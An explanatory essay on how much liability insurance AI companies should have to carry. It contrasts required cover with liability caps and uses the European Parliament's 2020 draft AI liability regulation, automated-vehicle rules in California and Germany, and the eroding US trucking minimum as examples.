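# How Much Cover AI Companies Should Have to Carry: Minimum Amounts and Liability Caps

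## What a required amount of cover is and why laws set one

Liability insurance pays for harm that the policyholder causes to other people, up to a limit, in return for a regular premium. If an insured driver injures a cyclist, for example, the insurer pays the compensation the driver owes. The insurance covers accidents and carelessness but not deliberate harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 percent of all payments to victims of civil wrongs.

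Many laws make this insurance compulsory. Massachusetts did so for cars in 1927, and every other US state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Nearly all major oil terminals turn away tankers that lack liability cover. Contractors and nuclear operators also have to show that they can pay for the harm they might do. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues for extending such requirements to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

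Lawyers often call such a duty "financial responsibility" because insurance is only one way to meet it. Depending on the law, a company may instead be able to provide a bank guarantee or prove that it has enough assets of its own. The law has to set an amount in each case. That amount is an open question for AI companies, and even Weil, who wants the insurance to be mandatory, leaves the minimum to the government.

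### Four figures that look alike

Required cover is the minimum amount of insurance, or other proof of ability to pay, that a company must hold by law. The company can buy more, and the minimum does not limit what it owes its victims.

A liability cap is the most that a law lets victims recover from the liable party, whatever their losses. Under a €2 million cap, a company with €10 billion in the bank owes at most €2 million. If the law instead requires €2 million of cover and sets no cap, the company owes the full loss, but only €2 million of it is guaranteed in advance. Legislators can set both a cap and a required amount of cover, and if the two are equal, victims can't recover more than the insured amount.

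A policy limit is the most an insurer will pay under a policy, either for each event or for the whole policy period. The insurance contract sets this limit, not a statute, and a company can owe far more than the limit. CSIS gives OpenAI's reported insurance as about $300 million, and notes that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own balance sheet.

The retention is the first part of a loss, which the insured company pays itself. Insurers like retentions because a company with its own money at stake has a reason to avoid accidents. But a large retention can greatly reduce the protection that required cover gives victims. If a €2 million policy includes a retention of €1.5 million, the insurer pays at most €500,000, and victims depend on the company having enough money to pay the rest when they claim.

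### What "€2 million" can mean

Suppose a company sells an AI system that controls the chlorine in public swimming pools. In March a faulty update injures three swimmers at one pool, who lose €3 million, €1.5 million and €500,000. In September a separate fault at another pool injures one swimmer, who loses €1.5 million. The year's losses total €6.5 million. The company has €2 million of insurance with no retention.

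| The €2 million applies to | Insurer pays for March | Insurer pays for September | Losses the insurance leaves over |
|---|---|---|---|
| each victim | €4 million | €1.5 million | €1 million |
| each event | €2 million | €1.5 million | €3 million |
| the whole year | €2 million | nothing | €4.5 million |

With a limit per victim, only the worst-injured swimmer gets less than they lost. With a limit per event, the three swimmers injured in March share €2 million, which is 40 cents for each euro they lost if they divide it in proportion. A limit for the year, which insurers call an aggregate limit, leaves the least for whoever is injured last. The September swimmer gets nothing from the insurer because the March accident used up the money.

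How much victims can recover then depends on what counts as one event. Trout gives the example of a technology company with a limit of $5 million per claim and a data breach that affects 100,000 customers. If the customers file 50 separate lawsuits, the insurer still pays at most $5 million, because all the suits arise from one error. This problem is worse for AI than for most products because many businesses build on the same few models. CSIS warns that a single model failure could cause thousands of losses at once among unrelated policyholders. A required amount "per event" might leave each victim with very little if a court counts all the losses from a faulty model as one event.

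The year also needs a definition, because policies differ in which claims they cover. Occurrence-based policies cover every incident that happens during the policy period, even if the victim sues much later. A State of Oregon glossary lists professional liability among the fields where this coverage may be hard to get. A claims-made policy, as the State of Nevada defines it, covers only claims that arrive during the policy period or an agreed extension. With this kind of policy, a swimmer hurt in December who sues in February would depend on the next year's policy, which may not exist if the company has closed by then.

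Lawyers' fees can also reduce the amount available to claimants. Under an ordinary commercial general liability policy, the insurer pays for the company's legal defence on top of the limit, but many other policies count defence costs against the limit. Fehling and Koelz (2023) point out that this is common in errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work and is one way insurers already cover AI. The industry calls such policies "burning limits", and Harrington explains in *Limiting Defense Within Limits* that each euro spent on the defence leaves one euro less for claimants. If the pool company's insurer spends €600,000 contesting the March claims under a yearly limit of €2 million, €1.4 million is left for the swimmers.

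In 2023, Nevada banned liability policies that count defence costs against the limit. Within months, the state's insurance commissioner narrowed the ban to exclude most errors-and-omissions policies (Payne & Fears, 2023). Clyde & Co's *AB 206 would allow insurers to issue eroding limits liability insurance policies* (2025) describes a later bill to repeal the ban. New York allows many types of policy to count defence costs against the limit if the limit is at least $500,000 per occurrence, according to Bradley's *Exploring Nevada's "Defense Within Limits" Laws* (2025). If a statute requires "€2 million of cover" without mentioning defence costs, the insurer's standard form determines whether the full amount is available for compensation.

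### Why a law sets an amount at all

The usual case for AI liability, made in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), is that a developer will look for risks and build protections before release if it expects to pay for harm. This assumes that the developer can pay.

A company is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full damages a court could order against it. A company worth €10 million loses that €10 million whether its product does €10 million of damage or €1 billion. A precaution that would cut the damage from €1 billion to €100 million would greatly benefit everyone except the company's owners, who lose the company either way. The company may therefore take too little care, and if an accident happens, its bankruptcy leaves most of the loss with the victims.

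Compulsory insurance tackles both problems. Victims have a second party to collect from, and the company pays for the danger in advance. Because the insurer's own capital is at stake, it charges a premium that reflects the expected losses, so a company that can show it is careful should pay less. Trout explains that insurance has to be mandatory because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against debts it would never have to pay. For insurance to encourage care, Trout adds, the insurer must be able to see how careful the company is and must adjust the premium to match. Otherwise, insurance may make the company less careful, because someone else now bears the loss. This danger grows with the amount of cover, so a higher required amount is not necessarily safer.

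How much this problem affects AI companies depends on the size of the disaster. Trout, who works for a specialist AI insurer, asked in 2025 which developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. The largest companies could therefore pay for ordinary harms even without insurance. Weil is concerned with larger harms. By one estimate, the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A disaster involving AI might be just as expensive, and private insurers and investors could not raise that much. Weil would require cover for harms that private capital can pay for and use other tools for larger ones. Some harm will exceed any amount a legislature picks, and the dispute is over what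 that amount should be.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

Apart from rules for automated vehicles, no known AI law or pending bill sets an amount of required cover. One may exist outside the United States, where AI bills get less attention. The European Parliament proposed fixed sums in 2020, but they never became law.

The main frontier-AI statutes are those of California, New York and Illinois, whose governor signed its law in July 2026. None is known to specify a required amount of cover. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with international approaches and finds four recurring measures, which do not include insurance: a written safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

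The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors. According to Weil, linking those audits to insurance would require an amendment. Other federal proposals address liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has titles on developer and deployer liability but none on insurance. In October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

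States are moving the same way. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would treat chatbots as consumer products and make their providers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reported that it has been in an Assembly committee since October. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found legal experts doubtful that existing law is strong enough. More liability without required cover does not reduce the judgment-proof problem and, if anything, widens the gap between what a company can owe and what it can pay.

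A large sum in an AI bill may set something other than a required amount of cover. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the advocacy group drafted for state legislatures, sets $1 billion as the amount of property damage above which a harm counts as catastrophic and strict liability begins. It also caps most civil penalties at $5 million. The bill's opening findings describe harms too large for any victim or downstream business to insure against, but no clause requires the developer to carry insurance.

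SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supports, would protect developers from lawsuits over harms that reach a $1 billion threshold if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill also has a $1 billion damage threshold. The $1 million in SB 315, the Illinois frontier statute, is a maximum fine, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. None of these sums is an amount that a company must have available to compensate victims.

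### Four ways to choose the amount

A legislature could fill the gap by writing a fixed sum into the statute, as the European Parliament proposed and as some automated-vehicle laws do. It could make the sum grow with the company's revenue, or with the computing power or capability of its AI system. It could have someone estimate the worst loss the company might plausibly cause and require cover for that amount. Or it could require as much cover as insurers are willing to sell.

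## The European Parliament's fixed sums of 2020

The simplest of the four methods is to write a fixed amount into the statute. Companies then know how much insurance they must buy, and an inspector only has to compare a policy with that amount. Every company faces the same rule, so none can get a lower amount by persuading an official that its system is safer than a competitor's.

A fixed sum also helps insurers, especially with a new technology. To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how often accidents will happen and how much each will cost, and both estimates are poor when there are few past claims to study. A fixed requirement lets the insurer cap its cost per accident by setting the policy limit at the required sum. Suppose it insures 1,000 delivery drones for €2 million per accident and expects one to five serious accidents a year. It would pay out at most €2 million to €10 million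 a year, or €2,000 to €10,000 per drone. The insurer can start with a premium near the top of that wide range and lower it as it learns more.

The company that flies the drones gets the same certainty only if the law also caps its liability. It can then tell investors the most an accident could cost it.

In 2020 the European Parliament proposed to give both sides this certainty. Its resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), asks the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose a regulation on harm caused by AI systems, and includes a complete draft. Members adopted the resolution on 20 October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work. They wanted "maximal legal certainty" for everyone involved and worried that liability would make it harder for start-ups to raise money. Before the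 vote, Axel Voss, the member in charge of the resolution, said "Our economic survival is at stake", according to Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems*.

### Who would have had to insure

Article 4 makes the operator of a high-risk AI system strictly liable for harm the system causes. The operator can't escape liability by showing that the system acted autonomously. The only general defence is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event beyond the operator's control.

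There are two kinds of operator. A city transport company that runs driverless buses is the frontend operator, because it has some control over the risk and benefits from the service. A software company that continuously defines how the buses drive, and supplies their data and essential support, is the backend operator. Victims can claim the full amount the law allows from either one, and the two then divide the bill according to how much control each had.

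A system counts as high-risk only if it appears in an annex to the regulation, and the Parliament left that annex blank. The first draft of the resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020), had listed five types of system there: drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and autonomous machines for cleaning public places. None of these resembles a chatbot or a general-purpose model. The Commission could have added such systems later, since the adopted text required it to review the list at least every six months.

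For unlisted systems, Article 8 keeps liability based on fault. It presumes that the operator was at fault, but the operator can rebut this by proving that it chose a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates. National law determines how much victims of these systems receive.

Article 4 also requires both kinds of operator to hold liability insurance that is "adequate in relation to the amounts and extent of compensation" in Articles 5 and 6. The Parliament took the idea from compulsory motor insurance. A policy that an operator already holds under another law counts if it covers the same amounts. Article 4 sets no figure of its own, so the required cover follows from the liability cap.

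Article 4 requires "adequate" cover but does not specify whether the full sum must be available for each accident or only once a year. It also has no rule on retentions or defence costs, so an operator might meet the requirement with a policy that pays victims much less than its stated limit.

### Ten people hurt by one bus

Article 5 caps what an operator pays at €2 million for death or for harm to the health or physical integrity of "an affected person", and at €1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm. Significant immaterial harm here means serious harm to someone's personal interests that leads to a verifiable economic loss. A victim who also has a contractual claim against the operator gets nothing under the regulation for property damage or immaterial harm worth less than €500. The Parliament left this threshold open to revision.

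Under the second paragraph of the article, the €2 million maximum is shared by everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system, rather than applying to each victim separately. If their combined compensation exceeds the maximum, each payment shrinks in proportion until the total fits. If the victims' losses add up to L, which is more than the cap M, a victim who lost x receives x × M / L.

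Suppose a driverless bus runs into a crowd and injures ten people, who lose €800,000 each. Their losses total €8 million. The €2 million cap covers a quarter of that, so each person receives €200,000. If the bus had injured only one of them, that person would have received the full €800,000, because a single loss of that size is well below the cap.

The pro-rata rule in the article's second paragraph only makes sense if all victims share one €2 million limit, although the wording of the first paragraph suggests a separate limit for each victim. If ten people each had a limit of €2 million, their compensation could never exceed the combined limit of €20 million, so there would never be anything to reduce. The rule is easy to miss, and Parltrack's summary of the vote lists both maximums without it.

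The draft regulation does not define "the same operation", although how much an operator owes can depend heavily on what it means. Suppose a faulty update makes ten delivery robots swerve, and each hits one person. This looks like ten operations of ten systems, so each victim could claim up to €2 million and all would recover their €800,000. The fault and the injuries could be the same as in the bus accident, but the operator would owe €8 million instead of €2 million. If a single program on a remote server steers all ten robots, a court would have to decide whether it had carried out one operation or ten. This question would come up often because most AI services run on shared servers.

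### Which losses count

Article 6 lists the losses the operator must pay for, within the caps. If the victim dies, the operator pays for medical treatment, lost earnings and increased needs before death, and for the funeral. The operator must also support anyone the victim had a legal duty to maintain, including a child conceived but not yet born, for as long as the victim could have expected to live. If the victim survives, the operator pays for medical treatment, lost earning capacity and any medically certified increase in needs.

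These are all economic losses, so the amount varies greatly from one victim to another. If a cleaning robot kills a retired person with no dependants, the operator may owe little more than hospital and funeral bills. A 25-year-old who can no longer work, and would have earned €50,000 a year for 40 years, loses €2 million in earnings, before any reduction for receiving the money early. The cost of care is added to that. One badly injured person's losses could therefore reach the cap, although most individual victims' losses probably would not.

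Article 6 does not mention pain or distress. Galbois-Lehalle (2021), in *AI and Civil Liability*, concluded that purely moral damage, such as psychological distress without a physical injury, seems to be excluded. She hoped that courts would treat the suffering that comes with an injury as part of the damage to health. French and Italian courts compensate several kinds of moral damage that the regulation would apparently have left out.

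The article also appears to contain a mistake. Its paragraph on surviving victims places their compensation "within the amount set out in Article 5(1)(b)", which is the €1 million cap for property and immaterial harm. The cap for injuries is in Article 5(1)(a). Read literally, the text would cap compensation for someone paralysed for life at half the maximum for a death. This was almost certainly unintended, since Article 5 puts both death and injury under the €2 million cap. The same cross-reference is in the draft of May 2020, and nobody corrected it in the five months before the vote.

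### How €10 million became €2 million

Voss's first draft proposed much higher figures, €10 million for death and injury and €2 million for property. Each was a total for everyone harmed by a single operation, as the draft refers to "one or several persons" and a "maximum total amount". The draft had the same pro-rata rule, which fitted the rest of the article because the sums were already shared.

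The table shows the difference for people who lose €800,000 each in a single accident.

| People injured | Total loss | Each receives under the draft of May 2020 | Each receives under the adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €1.6 million | €800,000 | €800,000 |
| 10 | €8 million | €800,000 | €200,000 |
| 20 | €16 million | €500,000 | €100,000 |
| 50 | €40 million | €200,000 | €40,000 |

Under the first draft, all ten people in the bus accident would have recovered their full losses.

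The lower figures appear in Parltrack's *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)*, which records the changes that Nart, a Spanish member, proposed in committee. He wanted to cut the caps to €2 million and €1 million. Another of his amendments rewrote their explanation so that the cap concerned the damage "a single person" suffered from a single operation. The adopted text has the same figures and nearly the same explanation.

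This history suggests how the contradiction in Article 5 may have come about. Changing the limit from €10 million per accident to €2 million per person would be a reasonable trade. Someone injured alone would have a lower limit, but the victims of an accident with more than five would have a higher one between them. The Parliament rewrote the first paragraph of the article in terms of "an affected person" but kept the second, which makes victims share the limit. The second paragraph still refers to "maximum total amounts", although the Parliament took the word "total" out of the first. As a result, all the victims of an accident share €2 million, a cut of 80 percent in the cap for deaths and injuries. It is unclear whether members intended this or overlooked it.

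The smaller sums also have to cover more kinds of harm. The draft had excluded immaterial harm, but the adopted text includes it under the same €1 million cap as property damage. The adopted text also extends the rules to backend operators, who must hold their own insurance. Because they owe the same debt as the frontend operator, victims can collect from a second company, but the maximum they can recover stays the same.

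Some members wanted no caps at all. According to Parltrack, Evelyne Gebhardt, who followed the file for the Socialists and Democrats, proposed retitling Article 5 "Full compensation for damages" and deleting both the maximums and the pro-rata rule. She also proposed deleting the paragraph that requires insurance and adding a fund for cases where no insurance exists. Victims could then have claimed damages without limit, but with less assurance that a particular operator could pay.

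Emmanuel Maurel, of the Left group, argued that a guarantee of full compensation would force developers to pay more attention to security. Parltrack's *Activities of Emmanuel MAUREL related to 2020/2014(INL)* shows that he also wanted the regulation to give only "indicative" amounts. Yet his amendments to Article 5 kept the caps of €10 million and €2 million.

### The reasons given for the caps

EU laws open with numbered recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles and help courts to interpret them. In recital 5, the European Parliament wrote that victims of AI systems need a right "to full compensation for the harm or damage that they have suffered". The phrase resembles an amendment from the committee stage, and it follows a passage in the same recital about the importance of small companies and start-ups. The two aims conflict, and Article 5 favours the companies, since the ten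 people hit by the bus would get only 25 percent of full compensation.

In Recital 16, the Parliament justifies the low cap by comparing the regulation with the Product Liability Directive of 1985, the EU law on defective products. That directive let each country cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. The Parliament reasoned that the regulation could have a much lower cap because it concerns only one person harmed by one operation of an AI system.

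If that were true, €2 million would be a fairly generous limit. But Article 5 has a rule for several people harmed by one operation, so the drafters plainly expected such cases. They expected most claims to arise where a system operates in a public space and exposes many people to a risk (recital 12). In defining high-risk systems, they also made the number of people affected one measure of how severe the harm could be (recital 13). A system could therefore be listed as high-risk because it might injure fifty people at once, while the cap on its operator's liability was justified by an example with a single victim.

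The equivalent recital in Voss's draft avoided this problem. It justified the lower cap by referring only to a single operation, not to a single person, and the €10 million was a total for one operation. The explanation therefore matched the rule, though one can still argue that €10 million was too low.

### Criticism and possible replies

Galbois-Lehalle objected that the caps contradict the principle of full compensation, and that an operator may face less liability for a system that the EU considers highly dangerous than for one that it does not. Victims of a system that is not on the high-risk list claim under national law, which can be generous in countries such as France and Belgium. If the bus were unlisted, the ten victims could recover up to €8 million under a national law without a cap, but only €2 million once the Commission listed it.

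The drafters could reply that victims of listed systems, in return, don't have to argue about fault, while the operator of an unlisted system owes nothing if it proves that it took due care. A guaranteed €2 million may be worth more than a chance of €8 million. In the bus example, the two are worth the same on average if the operator of the unlisted bus loses one case in four. If it loses more often, it would save money by having the bus listed.

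This reply works well for small accidents, since losses below €2 million do not reach the cap and strict liability makes them easier to claim. It weakens as losses grow. With losses of €40 million, victims would be better off under the cap only if the operator of an unlisted system would win more than 95 percent of the time. The objection is therefore strongest for the disasters that were the reason for having a high-risk list.

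The cap is also limited to compensation under this regulation. Article 2 leaves other claims in place, including claims under contracts and product liability law. The people hit by the bus could take the €2 million from the operator and seek the remaining €6 million from the manufacturer, if they could prove that the bus was defective. That may be difficult because, as the Parliament acknowledged, the opacity of AI systems can hide which code or input caused an accident.

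It is unclear whether victims could use product liability law to recover more than the cap from a company that both builds and runs its system. Under Article 11, the regulation prevails over the Product Liability Directive when the frontend operator is also the producer. A robotaxi company that designs its own vehicles could therefore argue that it owes no more than €2 million, whichever law the victims invoke. The victims would answer that Article 2 preserves product liability claims against the operator. The draft does not resolve this conflict. A developer that offers its own AI model directly to the public would be in much the same position.

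Recital 22 would encourage member states to set up a temporary special compensation fund if an event causes collective damage that "significantly exceeds" the caps. The victims of the bus accident might recover their missing €6 million from such a fund. Funds could also help people harmed by a dangerous system that was not yet on the list and therefore not insured.

Victims could not count on a compensation fund, however, because the recital only encourages governments to set one up and creates no right to payment. It does not specify who would pay into the fund, how much it would hold or how far losses must exceed the caps. Two people with the same injury might receive very different amounts if only one of their governments set up a fund. If a government used tax revenue, the public would pay for harm above €2 million while the operator kept its profits. Voss rejected publicly funded compensation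 schemes as an unnecessary burden on taxpayers, but accepted temporary national funds for a mass-harm event on the scale of a large terrorist attack. An accident with ten victims would be far smaller than that, even though its losses would be four times the cap.

The remaining case for caps concerns insurance and small companies. The European Parliament noted that insurers lacked claims data and feared that uncertainty would make premiums prohibitively high. It was less confident than its rapporteur, Voss, who had written that the market would develop any new type of insurance operators needed. In the adopted text, Parliament conceded that insurers would need time and warned that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market would probably make premiums disproportionately high and encourage operators to choose the cheapest policy.

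These are good reasons to keep the required cover modest, but liability doesn't have to stop at the same amount, because the policy limit protects the insurer either way. The Parliament could have required the same insurance and left the operator to pay the rest from its own assets. Capping liability as well mainly protects the operator. That protection may decide whether anyone invests in a start-up with few assets, but a company with billions in the bank gets it too, because Article 5 makes no distinction by size.

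Under the list in the first draft, the same cap would apply to a pavement-cleaning robot and to a system that manages traffic for a whole city, though no single figure suits both. The Parliament provided for a review every three years, with data on accidents and insurance payments, but it gave the Commission power to change only the list of systems, so changing the sums would have required a new law.

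### What the EU did instead

A resolution of this kind obliges the Commission to respond, but not to propose what the Parliament wants. In September 2022 the Commission published two proposals, one to replace the Product Liability Directive and one for a new AI Liability Directive. The second proposal cites the 2020 resolution among the requests that led to it, but the Commission left out the resolution's central ideas, which were strict liability for operators, an insurance requirement and fixed sums.

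The AI Liability Directive would instead have helped victims prove their case under national law, mainly in two ways (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2023). In certain cases, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to what the AI system did or failed to do, unless the defendant showed otherwise. The victim would still have had to prove that this caused the damage. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Both measures would have made claims easier to win, but neither would have helped a victim if the defendant had no money to pay.

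The Commission withdrew even this narrower proposal in 2025. Discussions had stopped until the EU adopted its AI Act, a separate law on the safety of AI systems, and resumed after the Commission updated the text in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*. After the Commission announced in 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, a parliamentary committee went on examining it. But Kosma Złotowski, the member preparing that committee's opinion, strongly opposed keeping it, as Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve* reported.

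Support for strict liability has outlasted both texts. The European Parliament's study *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (July 2025) found that neither the new product liability rules nor the withdrawn directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI systems, and recommended a dedicated strict liability regime, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. The study describes the history of European policy in this field as "a great reversal". No legislative proposal has followed.

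The other proposal of 2022 did become law, as the Product Liability Directive of 2024. It treats software as a product, so it covers AI systems, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It no longer lets countries cap a producer's total liability at €70 million or more. In recital 16, the Parliament had defended its own low cap by pointing to this higher one. The directive doesn't require insurance either. A company that sells a defective AI system in the EU after that date will owe injured people their full losses, but it does not have to show in advance that it could pay them.

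## How fixed minimums work and age in practice

Fixed amounts for road vehicles have been in force for decades, and some now apply to automated vehicles, whereas no court ever applied the European Parliament's sums.

### California's $5 million

A company that wants to test self-driving vehicles on California's roads must prove to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that it could pay $5 million in judgments for injury, death or property damage. It can use an insurance policy, a certificate of self-insurance or a surety bond, which is a financial firm's promise to pay if the company doesn't. The testing rule took effect in September 2014, according to the history note in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. The text of a 2024 bill on LegiScan shows that companies need the same $5 million for commercial use.

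California's reason for choosing $5 million is unclear. The regulation refers to "a judgment or judgments", which suggests one total for the company rather than an amount for each vehicle or accident. On that reading, a start-up with one test car needs the same cover as a company with 1,000 robotaxis, for which $5 million is only $5,000 per vehicle. Any other insurance requirements for the vehicles apply in addition.

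One badly injured person can use up the whole amount. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car knocked her into its path. Cruise reportedly settled with her for $8 million to $12 million. Cruise had a rich parent company, but a start-up with only the required cover might have had to leave about half of the settlement unpaid.

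In April 2026 the California DMV allowed self-driving trucks that weigh 10,001 pounds or more. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers must complete 500,000 miles of testing at each phase, ten times the distance for lighter vehicles. The required cover appears not to have changed. The draft rules in the DMV's *Express Terms* (2025) kept the $5 million for testing permits, with no separate amount for trucks, and its *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026) lists no further amendment to that section. The DMV thus appears to have reflected the greater danger of heavy trucks only in the test distance, whereas aviation rules often require more cover for heavier aircraft.

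### Germany's doubled maximums

Germany's best-known figures for automated driving are liability caps, not required cover. Under its Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper is strictly liable for harm it causes, up to a total of €5 million for deaths and injuries in one event and €1 million for property damage. The caps double to €10 million and €2 million if automated driving caused the harm, according to the text published by the justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz). They apply only to this strict liability, so a victim who can prove fault may be able to claim more under other laws.

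In Germany, as in the Parliament's draft, all the victims of an accident share the maximum, but the German maximum is five times as high. The ten people hit by the driverless bus would each recover their full €800,000 in Germany, instead of €200,000 under the draft.

The cap also rises by €600,000 for each injured passenger beyond the eighth if the vehicle belongs to a commercial passenger service. A driverless bus that injured 28 passengers would therefore have a cap of €10 million plus 20 times €600,000, or €22 million. This is a simple way to tie the cap to the size of an accident without estimating the worst case. However, only passengers count toward the increase, so injuries to pedestrians do not raise the cap.

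Germany doubled the caps for automated driving in 2017 to reflect the greater risk from system errors, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service. That risk doesn't explain why the caps rose by a factor of two. While the bill was before the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, the Saxon minister Dulig argued that the government had chosen a flat sum because it had no experience to go on, which made the figure look arbitrary. He suggested, among other things, having no cap at first and setting one when enough data existed.

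Nine years later there is still little data. In April 2026 no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for Level 4 automation, which lets a vehicle operate without a driver in an approved area. The authorities had approved two Level 3 systems, which drive under certain conditions but can prompt the driver to take over. Dulig's proposal would have left strict liability uncapped during that time, but this might have cost insurers very little because so few automated vehicles were on the road.

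### What inflation does to a fixed sum

Congress decided in 1980 that trucking companies carrying ordinary freight between US states must have at least $750,000 of cover for each accident. The figure applied in full from 1985 and has not changed since.

The US consumer price index averaged 107.6 in 1985, when the $750,000 minimum took effect, and about 322 in 2025. To have the same purchasing power in 2025, the minimum would have had to be $750,000 × 322 / 107.6, or about $2.2 million. To match its value in 1980, when Congress picked the number, it would have had to be about $2.9 million.

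| Required cover | Took effect | Amount with the same purchasing power in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 for one person injured by a California driver | 1967 | $145,000 |
| $750,000 for an interstate truck accident | 1985 | $2.2 million |
| $5 million for a self-driving vehicle company in California | 2014 | $6.8 million |

If nobody changes a fixed minimum, even modest inflation of 3 percent a year halves its real value in about 23 years.

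Consumer price inflation also understates how far the minimum has fallen behind injury victims' losses, because medical care makes up much of those losses. US medical prices have risen roughly fivefold since 1985. If the trucking minimum had risen with them, it would now be about $3.75 million.

Liability caps also become outdated. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung schadensersatzrechtlicher Vorschriften* (1977), a Bundestag bill from Germany's governing parties, proposed changes to several liability laws, including the Road Traffic Act. Its first example of the law's shortcomings was that the fixed maximums no longer protected accident victims adequately. An outdated cap is worse for victims than an outdated minimum, because it also limits what they can claim from the company itself.

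### Four ways to keep an amount current

The European Commission adjusts the EU's motor insurance minimums every five years in line with the EU's index of consumer prices. The Motor Insurance Directive requires each member state to make drivers carry at least €6.45 million of cover for injuries per accident, or €1.3 million per injured person, and €1.3 million for property damage. The per-accident minimum for injuries was €5 million in the 2005 version of the rules, and it reached its present level without a political fight over each increase.

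The adjustment still comes late. The current five-year period ends on 22 December 2026, and the Commission then has six months to act. Consumer prices in the EU have risen by about a fifth since the last adjustment, much of it in 2022 and 2023, so the €6.45 million minimum should rise to around €7.7 million. People injured in the meantime have been protected by a smaller minimum than intended. Annual indexation would nearly remove this delay, but policies would have to change more often.

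California scheduled increases in the minimum cover for ordinary drivers. From 1967 until the end of 2024, they needed $15,000 for one injured person and $30,000 for everyone injured in an accident. A 2022 law doubled both amounts from January 2025 and will raise them to $50,000 and $100,000 in 2035. Drivers and insurers know years ahead what cover they will need. But inflation had eroded the minimum so much that the new $30,000 buys only about a fifth of what $15,000 bought in 1967. The 2035 increase amounts to growth of about 5 percent a year from 2025, which will restore a little more of the lost value if inflation stays below that rate. After 2035, inflation will erode the amounts again unless the legislature passes another law.

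A law can instead order a review, but this does not oblige anyone to change the amount. Germany's 2017 reform required the transport ministry to evaluate the new rules after the end of 2019, and the reinsurer Gen Re expected that this could reopen the question of liability. The caps for automated driving were still the same in September 2026 as in 2017, although German consumer prices had risen by more than a quarter. The reviewers also had almost no accidents to study.

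The fourth option is to let an agency set the amount. US trucking law does this in part, since $750,000 is only the lowest figure the Department of Transportation may choose. The department's trucking regulator began considering an increase in 2014 and asked the public for evidence. It dropped the idea in 2017, saying it had too little data to justify a proposal. In principle an agency can respond to new evidence faster than a legislature, but it has to defend its decision with that evidence, and when there is little evidence, keeping the current amount is the easiest decision to defend.

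California's statute on self-driving vehicles sets the amount of cover for commercial use at $5 million and lets the DMV specify the form of the insurance, bond or self-insurance, according to the text on LegiScan. That may help explain why the DMV could rewrite so much of its rulebook in 2026 without changing the amount.

Indexation is the only one of the four that needs no further decision, so it is the most reliable protection against inflation. It cannot correct an amount that was wrong from the start or no longer fits the risk. To correct such amounts, a law also needs a review, ideally with a deadline for a decision.

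### The fight over the trucking minimum

Raising a minimum after decades of neglect is much harder than keeping it up to date. If Congress had indexed the trucking minimum in 1985, it would have risen by about 2.8 percent a year. Congress would now have to triple it to catch up. In 2021 the House passed a transport bill with a minimum of $2 million, but the infrastructure law that came out of the Senate omitted the increase.

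The argument on behalf of victims is that letting inflation shrink the minimum cuts their protection without a vote in Congress. Suppose a truck hits a family car and three people each lose $1 million. If the trucking company has only the minimum $750,000 of cover and almost no assets, each of them gets $250,000. The victims, their health insurers and public programmes bear the remaining $2.25 million, while the company can close and its owner can start another one. Congress meant the minimum to prevent this.

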